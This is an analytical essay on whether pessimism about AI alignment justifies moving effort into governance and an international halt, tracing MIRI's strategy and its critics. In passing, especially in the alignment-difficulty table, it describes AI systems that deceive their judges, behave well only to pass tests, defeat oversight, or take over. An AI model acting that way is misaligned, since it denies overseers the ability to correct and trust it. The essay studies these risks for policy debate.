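# Whether believing AI alignment is very hard implies shifting effort to governance

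## The inference and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. It is motivated by the worry that people might permanently lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work, if it had goals that nobody intended. Alignment researchers look for a technical solution through training methods, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and theory. Governance work addresses the same danger through policy research, lobbying, diplomacy and public advocacy that aim to change how companies and states build and use AI. Its most drastic possible result is a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) for a long or indefinite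 period.

Some people who think alignment is very hard conclude that effort should move from the research to the politics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, is a prominent example. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put its two changed beliefs into a single sentence: it had less hope that humanity would solve alignment in time, and more hope, "relatively speaking", in agreements between governments to stop frontier development. Written out in steps, the inference is this:

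1. Researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment before someone builds dangerous AI systems.
2. Governance work, above all work towards a halt, has a better chance of preventing the disaster.
3. The next person or dollar therefore does more good in governance work than in alignment research.
4. So effort should shift from alignment research to governance work.

### What has to be true besides the first premise

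The case for shifting effort to governance depends on the chance of halting AI development as well as the difficulty of alignment. Someone who puts the chance of solving alignment in time at 2% and the chance of a halt at 0.1% could still choose technical work. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI long had more hope in technical research, even though it had produced little, because the obstacles to an international agreement looked so large. MIRI now favors policy efforts because, although they "seem very unlikely to save us", every other plan it knows of seems even less likely to work.

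The inference then moves from better odds to a better use of the next dollar. An approach's odds reflect all the effort put into it so far, while its marginal value is the good done by the next person or dollar. The two can differ, because a promising approach may already have all the people it can use, and an unpromising one may be unpromising partly because few have tried it. One commenter on MIRI's update made the second argument about alignment. By that person's rough guess, only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on the problem, many of them with similar background assumptions, so their lack of success is weak evidence that more people would fail. Anyone who moves from the second line of the inference to the third still has to answer this argument.

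The inference also assumes that effort can go only to alignment research or governance. Another reader of MIRI's update asked how to divide marginal effort between pursuing a halt and speeding up human cognitive enhancement, for instance by uploading minds to computers. According to a footnote in the update, MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should leave the problem to smarter successors. On that view, governance work could be a better use of effort than alignment research but a worse use than some third option.

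Finally, the inference treats alignment research and governance work as rivals, though they partly depend on each other. A halt to AI development would not itself solve alignment. MIRI wants a halt to last until humanity's knowledge has "drastically changed", so someone has to keep advancing that knowledge. If every researcher moved into governance and they secured a halt, nobody would be left to use the extra time for alignment research. So even a sound version of the inference supports some shift toward governance, but its four lines don't determine how large the shift should be.

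### Intrinsic and in-time difficulty

"Very unlikely to solve alignment in time" conflates two quantities. Intrinsic difficulty is how much work alignment takes. In-time difficulty is how unlikely researchers are to finish that work before someone builds dangerous systems, so it depends on both the intrinsic difficulty and the time available.

Suppose aligning a superintelligence takes three years of ordinary engineering, but a company will have one running in eighteen months. The problem is easy, but the solution comes too late. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, but the delay risked no disaster, so the problem was extremely hard without being hard to solve "in time".

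MIRI's premise is about time, so it depends on a forecast. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly everything people can) was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The commenter who complained of too few original attempts thought it possible to solve technical alignment within ten years. If it took ten, the solution would come a year after AGI on the median forecast and more than four years before it on the mean forecast, even though the problem is equally hard in both cases.

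Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, makes a similar distinction. His essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the "problem profile", which is how hard the problem inherently is, from the "competence profile", which is how well people can respond to it. He counts three things towards competence: progress in safety techniques, accurate evaluation of risk, and restraint in developing capabilities, which is the subject of his later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In his terms, a halt improves the competence profile without changing the problem profile.

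Pessimists who agree that alignment is very hard should want different kinds of halt to AI development, depending on what they mean by "very hard". If the problem is easy but would be solved too late, a pause of a few years is enough. If it needs sixty years of theory, the halt requires a treaty that outlasts the governments that signed it. If alignment is impossible, only a permanent halt is long enough.

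### How hard is "very hard"?

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives the most detailed scale of intrinsic difficulty. The essay expands a thread by Chris Olah about how Anthropic's staff think of the problem. It defines difficulty as the complexity and effort of guiding an AI system's behaviour well enough to reduce the risk from dangerous, unaligned systems. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a large scale.

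| Level | What is enough | What the world is like at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No special effort | Systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings of a model's behaviour works, if done carefully |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human ratings are too sparse, and feedback from AI has to cover the unusual cases |
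| 4 | Scalable oversight | A system may please its human judges by deceiving them, so they need help to supervise what they could not judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AI systems also have to help invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Even perfect feedback on behaviour misses deception, so overseers must inspect the model's internal processes |
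| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Systems routinely defeat oversight, but people can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Capabilities jump so suddenly that nobody can experiment safely |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | No change to present-day kinds of system makes them safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

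The levels are ranked without any measure of the distances between them, though the author suspects big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. Two thresholds matter most. Past level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that understands its situation may behave well only to pass tests. Past level 7 comes what Soares calls a "sharp left turn", when a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier techniques fail. People who believe alignment is very hard in the sense the inference needs are mostly thinking of level 8 and above, where trial and error no longer helps. When GPT-4 was current, the author placed the techniques in use between levels 2 and 3, and substantial research at levels 4 to 6. The author acknowledges that the ordering is one person's attempt, and it provides terms for the dispute but doesn't establish which level is the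 true one.

A person's place on the scale also depends on what has to be aligned. One standard requires a technique that works however intelligent the system becomes. A weaker one requires only a technique that works on a system just capable enough to lower the overall risk, for example by doing alignment research. The essay attributes the weaker standard to Jan Leike and colleagues, who knew of no method that would scale indefinitely and thought none was needed. Someone could therefore put superintelligence at level 8 and an automated researcher at level 4, and remain fairly hopeful.

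*Ten Levels* supports more governance work at both ends of its scale of alignment difficulty, though for different purposes, so the case for governance does not grow steadily with difficulty. If alignment is easy, it would move resources to misuse, economic effects and geopolitics, since the danger of someone misusing an aligned system is the same however hard the system was to align. In the middle of the scale, it recommends pushing harder on alignment and using governance to give the leading projects time to apply the results. At the hard end, the first steps include technical work, namely robust testing and interpretability research on frontier systems, which would show that the pessimists are right and build the will to stop.

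The scale gives pessimists another reason to leave alignment research. A technique that is too weak for the true level can still make a system look aligned, and often makes it more useful and commercially attractive. If the true level is 8, much of the work on levels 2 to 5 could therefore do harm. This is a reason to stop certain research, but it doesn't establish whether to move into politics next. The author also thinks that uncertainty about the level weakens this reason somewhat.

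A second way to sort opinions looks at how much people have to do beyond what they would do anyway. *Different senses of alignment by default* arranges five views on a spectrum:

- Strong alignment by default: advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it, so alignment needs no special effort.
- Semi-weak alignment by default: misaligned systems are possible, but companies' ordinary incentive to sell safe products keeps them off the market.
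- Weak alignment by default: market incentives suffice once normal concern among employees, social norms and routine policy are added to them.
- Tractable alignment: the default is not enough, but targeted research, plausible new policies and more than usual care inside the companies are.
- Intractable alignment: catastrophe is likely unless the world radically curtails AI development.

The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under a rule against text written or edited with a language model, and the essay's probabilities are one person's impressions. Its categories are still useful because they expose a shortcut in the reasoning. The fifth view includes the need for a halt in its definition, so accepting it already means granting that only drastic restraint would work, but leaves open whether such restraint is achievable. The essay's author considers such restraint relatively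 intractable and prefers to plan for the fourth view.

At the optimistic end, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues from how existing models behave. It claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 is so strongly aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful, and that models that have not yet thought of taking over have no reason to start. This counts against anyone who predicted that systems like today's would be openly hostile, but much less against someone at level 4 or higher, who expects dangerous and safe systems to behave alike under observation.

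### From modest regulation to a halt

One organization can do several kinds of governance work. In a comment on a post by the forum user Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team listed a technical governance team, public communication and some work in Washington, though MIRI's tax status as a charity limits the Washington work. Technical governance research is technical work that makes it possible to design, check and enforce AI rules or agreements. It needs some of the same skills as alignment research, so an alignment researcher can move into governance without becoming a lobbyist.

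Governance efforts differ more in their aims than in their activities. Much governance work seeks rules that would let companies keep building more capable systems but require more care. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk by the law professor Gabriel Weil, sets out one such scheme. Developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had not been careless. They would have to carry insurance, with more required as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Courts would use punitive damages to address risks too large to insure. Taking risks would cost companies more money, but they would still decide whether to build.

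MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* calls for the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent disaster. Until there is the political will for that, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", which would not itself halt development but would create the legal and technical capacity to do so later.

The meaning of the second line of the inference can shift depending on which of these aims the reader has in mind. "Governance has a better chance" sounds plausible for liability rules and disclosure requirements because they are much easier to enact than a worldwide stop. But if alignment is at level 8, a company that is well insured and fully transparent can still build the system that nobody can control. For a thorough pessimist, the relevant probability is that of a lasting halt, and a government's success in passing a modest AI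 law is only indirect evidence about that.

### A field, an organization or a person

The claim that effort should shift doesn't specify whose effort. Applied to a whole field, it is about what share of the people and money should go to each kind of work. The commenter who counted ten to twenty original thinkers was arguing about the field as a whole. They called many policy efforts important bets but still wanted a larger share of the portfolio for people who develop their own angle on alignment.

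An organization has to consider what it does better than others could. Lisa Thiergart made this kind of argument in a dissent printed in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a policy push in the short term, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. She wanted more of that research to be technical work that supports regulation, such as safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from seeking substantial regulatory success within one to three years. Someone could accept everything MIRI believes about the difficulty of alignment and still agree with her.

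Whether an individual researcher should move to governance depends on their skills, which jobs are open, and who would do the work otherwise. If the field should move a fifth of its alignment researchers into governance, four out of five of those who hear that advice should stay where they are, probably including a specialist in the theory of idealized reasoning who dislikes meetings.

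## The case for shifting effort to governance

MIRI gave up on its main alignment research more than two years before it turned to governments. During that time, it already believed that alignment was very unlikely to be solved in time, but it didn't conclude that effort should move to policy. Its history therefore shows what else had to change before it reached that conclusion.

### A research program that moved too slowly

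MIRI started in 2000 with roughly the opposite aim. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked into the alignment problem. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, theoretical research on idealized reasoning and goal-directed systems. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new projects that involved more engineering.

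Those projects were an attempt to build AI differently. Developers produce today's systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and nobody designs the resulting reasoning. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find practical foundations for AI that people could align because they understood how it thought. MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

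Soares thought MIRI's work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how much remained to be done. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory. Only the difficulty of the domain would be evidence that alignment is hard for everyone. MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups.

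In 2020, MIRI's pessimism about alignment research still led it to look for different alignment research. The three long-term options it listed were to house a wider variety of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry the old insights forward in another form.

### The argument for trying something else

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (September 2021), an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. His first answer was "I don't know." He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He said people could hope for a miracle and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. MIRI explains in its guide to that year's conversations that by "miracle" he meant some part of his picture of the world turning out to be wrong in a helpful direction.

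Politics looked no better, since the world had failed even to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

In April 2022, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* challenged this position on its own terms. It listed four approaches with an outside chance of preventing disaster:

- persuading a large part of the AI field to work on safety instead of capabilities;
- solving technical alignment;
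- rethinking ethics to find a simple specification of what people value;
- getting countries to agree to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

These approaches have little in common, so the failure of one is weak evidence about the rest. Someone who is 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail should advise everyone to keep working on it only if they are even surer that the others will fail. The essay questions whether anyone could be that sure about approaches that had received so little effort. It argues that the alternatives deserve work if alignment's chance of success falls below some threshold, and asks where MIRI sets that threshold. MIRI might be right to continue the research it was good at, but it could have advised everyone else to do something different.

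One commenter thought that the author, like many people, was too confident that something would work if enough people tried. Another grouped all the political routes together as ways of not building AGI. The author replied that dismissing the whole group requires an argument that covers every route in it, which seems right. But the lack of past effort only justifies trying the alternatives. It doesn't show that most researchers should move to governance. It also supports alignment research, if the commenter in the previous section was right that only ten to twenty people have ever tried an original approach to the problem.

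### Buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a more quantitative case in November 2022, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They had previously urged nearly every technically skilled person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but had changed their minds. They assumed that AGI was likely to arrive in five to fifteen years and that current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to delay dangerous AI, and thought the share should be 40–60%.

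Their main reason was that if one person's efforts delay AGI by a year, the whole field gets another year to work. They also thought that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so when a median researcher helps delay AGI, most of the benefit comes from giving much better researchers more time.

Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers, ten of whom each do the work of fifty ordinary ones. Together the 300 do the work of 790 ordinary researchers. An ordinary researcher who leaves for a year to slow AI down then makes up for the lost research if they delay AI by 1/790 of a year, or about eleven hours.

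Delaying AI by eleven hours may be harder than it sounds. Under Akash Wasil's copy of the essay on another forum, a commenter called Linch pointed out that perhaps 30,000 people were working to advance AI capabilities, against about 300 on alignment. Linch concluded that, on a naive calculation, buying time was on average a hundred times less efficient than alignment research. In the example above, someone who cancels out one capabilities researcher for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, which is less than eighteen minutes. To break even, they would have to delay it 38 times as long. They could manage that by persuading a leading company to stop publishing its discoveries, but not by giving talks that change nobody's plans.

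Larsen and colleagues also argued that a year of delay is most valuable just before someone deploys a dangerous system. By then the field will be at its largest, researchers will know what kind of system they have to align, and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. One of their favorite projects was therefore to develop tests that could reveal dangerous behavior in a nearly finished model and persuade several companies to stop.

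Most of their proposals targeted AI companies. They wanted more outreach to researchers and executives, more agreements between companies, and more papers demonstrating theoretical dangers in real systems. They said they had less experience with governance and even less with interventions that involve governments. So the essay supports moving many people out of core alignment research, but only indirectly supports campaigning for a treaty. It also recommends that the most promising alignment researchers stay where they are, since the extra time is meant for their work.

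Larsen himself thought the best argument against buying time was that slowing the more careful companies could let a careless one build AGI first. He and his two co-authors accepted some of that risk because they believed most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all. The difficulty of alignment affects the choice here, because there is little benefit in a careful company finishing first if it has no idea how to align its system.

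### What changed in 2023

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, a change it announced in January 2024. It did so because it had become more hopeful about persuading the public and even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Its hope for a technical solution fell partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. For some of them, those releases made it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic advances.

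MIRI based that second shift on how people had reacted over the year:

- Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast Bankless got a better reception than MIRI had expected.
- In March he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week and, according to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, it led to concerned questions at a White House press briefing.
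- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger.
- The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- Late in the year, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

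Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to that forum still introduced MIRI as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

This is good evidence that politicians and the public would listen, which MIRI had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that they would act, because a senator can ask about doomsday without giving anything up, while a halt would require large sacrifices. MIRI called the success of its communications "moderate" and expected that public opinion would have to shift further. It also argued that even if policymakers rejected a halt at first, early work could help prepare for a warning shot, a visible AI failure short of catastrophe that might change what governments are willing to do.

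MIRI needed both pessimism about alignment and new hope in politics before it shifted to governance. In 2020 it was already pessimistic but had no new hope in politics, so it looked for other research. The pessimism mattered too, at least for one staff member, who commented on the strategy update that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe that alignment would come too late.

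MIRI makes the modest claim that policy is the least unlikely to succeed of the plans it knows. This would be true if policy had a 3% chance of success and alignment had 1%, or if the chances were 0.3% and 0.1%. A critic can't refute the claim by showing that a halt is improbable, because MIRI agrees. The critic has to name a plan with better odds. However, MIRI ranked only the plans it knew of, and by their chance of success rather than their marginal value.

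### How MIRI tries to persuade governments

MIRI's first choice is the halt described in the previous section. Its lesser request is the off switch, which would require AI companies and governments to agree in advance on international controls over computing power strong enough to stop any dangerous project, and on a quick procedure for using them. MIRI thinks that people should build superintelligence once they know how to do so safely and that never building it would be a tragedy, so it doesn't want a permanent ban.

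MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy follows from the size of that request. Lawmakers usually compromise, and MIRI fears a compromise on AI would be too weak to keep anyone alive. It believes lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore decided to be blunt. Many other groups already offered a softer message, it thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and it doubted that a mild warning could motivate a drastic response.

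MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially in national security, and the general public. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to technical experts, partly because they were best able to hold it to a high standard. It left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities to others. It also didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already scarce.

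A government could understand the danger and still keep going because it expects a rival to do the same, so "if and only if" is too strong. The weaker claim, that no government will agree to a halt without understanding the danger, is much easier to accept and is enough to justify a campaign of persuasion.

The campaign also depends on MIRI's credibility. One commenter on the strategy update worried that if MIRI relied entirely on the message that alignment is hard, apparent progress over the next few years might discredit it so badly that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Most people, the commenter thought, couldn't tell real progress from fake. The forum user orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. MIRI's staff agreed, and added that they also use other arguments. Skeptics commenting on the communications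 strategy were harsher. One complained that in twenty years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that events had confirmed, which made it hard to justify shutting down a whole field on its word.

### The 2025 book and MIRI's work since

By December 2024, MIRI was telling donors that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Its agent foundations team had left that year, and readers discussed the departure under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter.

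The campaign's central product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. They argue that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, but that nobody has built it yet and people can still prevent it (MIRI, 2025). MIRI recommends stopping the race through international coordination. The coordination has to be international because, if a single project anywhere is enough to kill everyone, one careful company or country can't remove the danger. MIRI published a draft treaty along with the book, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, later developed it into a fuller proposal.

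The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Reviewers were sharply divided, and its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. According to MIRI, several members of Congress said that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI added that it didn't know how much of this would lead to action.

By then MIRI consisted mainly of a communications team of about seven people and a governance team, and did a small amount of alignment research. Its projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research budget also mostly supports the new strategy, because it covers most of the governance work. The governance team's analysis, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rejected every course as unacceptably dangerous except an off switch followed by a halt.

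MIRI had worried that the people who used to fund its alignment research might not pay for a political campaign. In December 2025, its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. About 350 people, more than half of them new donors, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had funded MIRI before, added $1.6 million in matching funds.

MIRI then received two large gifts in early 2026. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Together with the fundraiser, the gifts would pay for about two years of work at the projected budget.

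Donors will pay for the new strategy, but it is harder to tell whether it works. Under a copy of MIRI's 2025 appeal, one reader asked which past projects had been "home runs" and how MIRI knew they had achieved anything valuable. MIRI was aware of part of this problem, since it wanted to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments and kinds of communication were effective.

MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes some of the work the money funds. In the second quarter of 2026, MIRI published an op-ed in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead coordination of a global halt. Its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and Soares and Bourgon appeared on television, at universities and in debates.

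MIRI's style had loosened a little since 2024. AI StopWatch, a new daily news service, also covered jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers who didn't worry about extinction would become more willing to hear about it. MIRI still left organizing protests to others, but it now told its readers where to register for a march.

The same newsletter contains evidence for and against the bet MIRI made in 2023. Anthropic had come out in favor of making a slowdown or temporary pause possible, which is close to MIRI's off switch. But at a public forum in April, more than two years after Schumer had asked for everyone's probability of doomsday, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" of the existential threat in the US Senate.

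Public attention grew much faster in the autumn, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. MIRI pointed to his resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* attributed much of the reaction to the fact that fear sells, but acknowledged that talk of mass extinction had spread further than even seasoned commentators would have expected. MIRI was right that people would listen, but its larger hope, that governments would then agree to stop, was still untested.

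### Reasons that don't require pessimism

Other advocates of governance have reasons that would matter even if alignment were fairly easy. The forum user sammyboiz gave three such reasons in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*. Sammyboiz supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international moratorium on frontier AI. The "EAs" in the title are effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

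One reason to shift effort to governance is that much alignment research also makes AI more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, and a researcher who works out what happens inside a model may also learn how to improve it. Sammyboiz mentions that Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, begged people to stop publishing research on what happens inside models. A piece of research does net harm if it brings dangerous systems closer by more time than it saves on alignment. For example, research that completes one month of the work alignment needs but brings dangerous systems two months closer leaves researchers a month worse off. If it completed six months of that work instead, they would be four months better off.

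Pessimism makes this argument stronger. If aligning superintelligence needs a completely different approach, improving present methods may do almost none of the necessary work but still speed up AI. But the argument has much less force against abstract theory or unpublished work, and MIRI's 2017 projects were largely private attempts to find alternatives to present methods. Someone who accepts the argument could respond by choosing projects more carefully or publishing less.

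Sammyboiz's next reason is that outside researchers can do less because only the leading companies have the most advanced models. This is an argument against independent alignment research on frontier models, but it could equally lead a researcher to take a job at one of those companies.

The last and most fundamental reason is that even if an independent researcher finds a good safeguard, a company may not use it, because it takes time and effort while competitors move ahead. Only rules that bind every company could fix that. This reason matters more the easier alignment is, because it applies only if there is a solution to use. It also supports much milder measures than a halt, since a law requiring every company to use the safeguard would be enough.

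One supporter in the comments went further and predicted that no leading company would ever announce that capabilities were outpacing alignment and pause its research until that changed. The commenter thought the only realistic option was social, moral, financial and government pressure. In 2026, AI executives called for a slowdown, which makes the companies seem more open to one than the commenter predicted. However, an executive can call for everyone to slow down without committing to do it alone.

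A critic in the same discussion thought alignment was proving much easier than people had expected in 2015. Another reader pointed out that this was no objection to putting governance first. The critic replied that the difficulty of alignment still affected what governance should aim for. *Ten Levels* makes a similar argument.

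## Positions that reject the inference

Few of the people who disagree with MIRI think governance is unimportant. Some stay in technical work because they don't expect AI development to be halted, or because they doubt that alignment is as hard as MIRI believes. Others want research and governance together because they think each is much less useful alone. Some people also favor governance because they think alignment is going fairly well.

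### Staying in technical work

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to achieve because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and countries had much less to gain by defecting. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to meet such a challenge, but the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

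Christiano differed from Yudkowsky in being less sure that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky relied largely on his own experience of working on the problem. But Christiano wrote that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure to solve alignment was weak evidence that the problem is hard. He argued that society had put very little effort into alignment and that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he expected them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

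He advised people who did think the situation looked doomed not to plan around alignment turning out to be easy in some particular way, because they would probably pick the wrong way. Instead, they should try to raise the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), which leaves them better placed to use a lucky break. This advice doesn't favor research over politics, since either could raise the log-odds.

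One of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky supports the shift to governance. Yudkowsky had discussed "pivotal acts", in which an AI company uses a powerful aligned system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, for example by restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano thought ordinary political influence was a better way to get such restrictions. He thought this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate. Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's premise, but he too ranked policy above pivotal acts if that premise was true.

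Someone who believes alignment is very hard can still stay in research if one more researcher does enough good. In an interview published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano supposed that AI brought a 10% risk and that excellent preparation could cut it to 5%. He thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, which would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000. He called this a good deal.

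Alignment work remains worthwhile even for someone far more pessimistic. If the whole field could raise humanity's chance of survival only from 1% to 2%, a person who contributed a thousandth of that gain would raise the chance by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average. But alignment would still be the wrong choice if the same person could save more lives in governance, and one person's share may be less than a thousandth because the field has grown since the interview.

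Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought that pessimism had distorted people's priorities. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field stopped growing and discovered nothing surprising. ("Dignity" is Yudkowsky's word for how competently humanity faces the problem.)

In Karnofsky's story, companies first build roughly human-level AI systems, and ordinary training happens to give them acceptable goals. Fairly simple precautions help, such as training some systems to argue that others are dangerous. Large numbers of these systems then work on aligning their successors, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments impose strict standards. Alignment research wouldn't have to keep up with capabilities for long, because a single scalable solution or decisive demonstration of danger could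 be enough.

Karnofsky discussed three main objections. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has aligned helpers, human-level systems might be very hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. That isn't very optimistic, since if the objections were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong.

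Karnofsky contrasted his view with that of people who think only a miracle can save us, and who conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time for the miracle and supporting brilliant people who might produce it. He thought that every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security work helps, because humanity isn't "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". This S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so doubling the odds of success raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%.

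His argument for spreading effort widely therefore depends on not being very pessimistic. He also suspected that the miracle view suited people who would rather do revolutionary intellectual work than deal with public relations. That criticism doesn't fit MIRI since it turned to public communication.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports more recent estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt ranks possible plans by how much political will they need. In Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures, and he estimates a 45% risk of AI takeover. In Plan A, countries slow AI down under a strong, enforced international agreement. He first estimated the risk under that plan at about 7% and later at about 19%.

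A researcher who expects the world to stay near Plan D can try to develop measures that those ten people could actually use. On the later figures, a political campaign would have to raise the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by about four percentage points to do as much good as research that cuts the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44%, and neither is obviously easier. The head of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, although people can change it. Greenblatt contributed to a proposal for Plan A in July 2026, so he doesn't treat Plan D as the goal.

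If AI development isn't halted, alignment research may have a more modest aim than finding a complete theory. In 2025, Anthropic described one such approach on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers audit a model several times during its development, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they try to identify the cause, undo as much of the fine-tuning as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Because researchers must be able to detect misalignment through audits, the approach would help least at the upper levels of the *Ten Levels* scale, where systems routinely defeat oversight.

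### Doing both

In *A playbook for AI risk reduction* (2023), Karnofsky recommended working on four things at once: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are both successful and careful, and information security. He thought any of them could reduce the risk from AI.

A stronger argument for combining research and governance is that each needs the other. For superintelligence to go well, someone has to find an alignment method that works, and everyone who builds superintelligence has to use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers find a method in time and, independently, a 20% chance that every developer would use it. The chance of both is 2%, and doubling either probability would double that chance.

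If researchers have only a 1% chance of finding an alignment method in time, even perfect rules for using it can't raise the chance of success above 1%. A pessimist should therefore want governance that also gives researchers more time.

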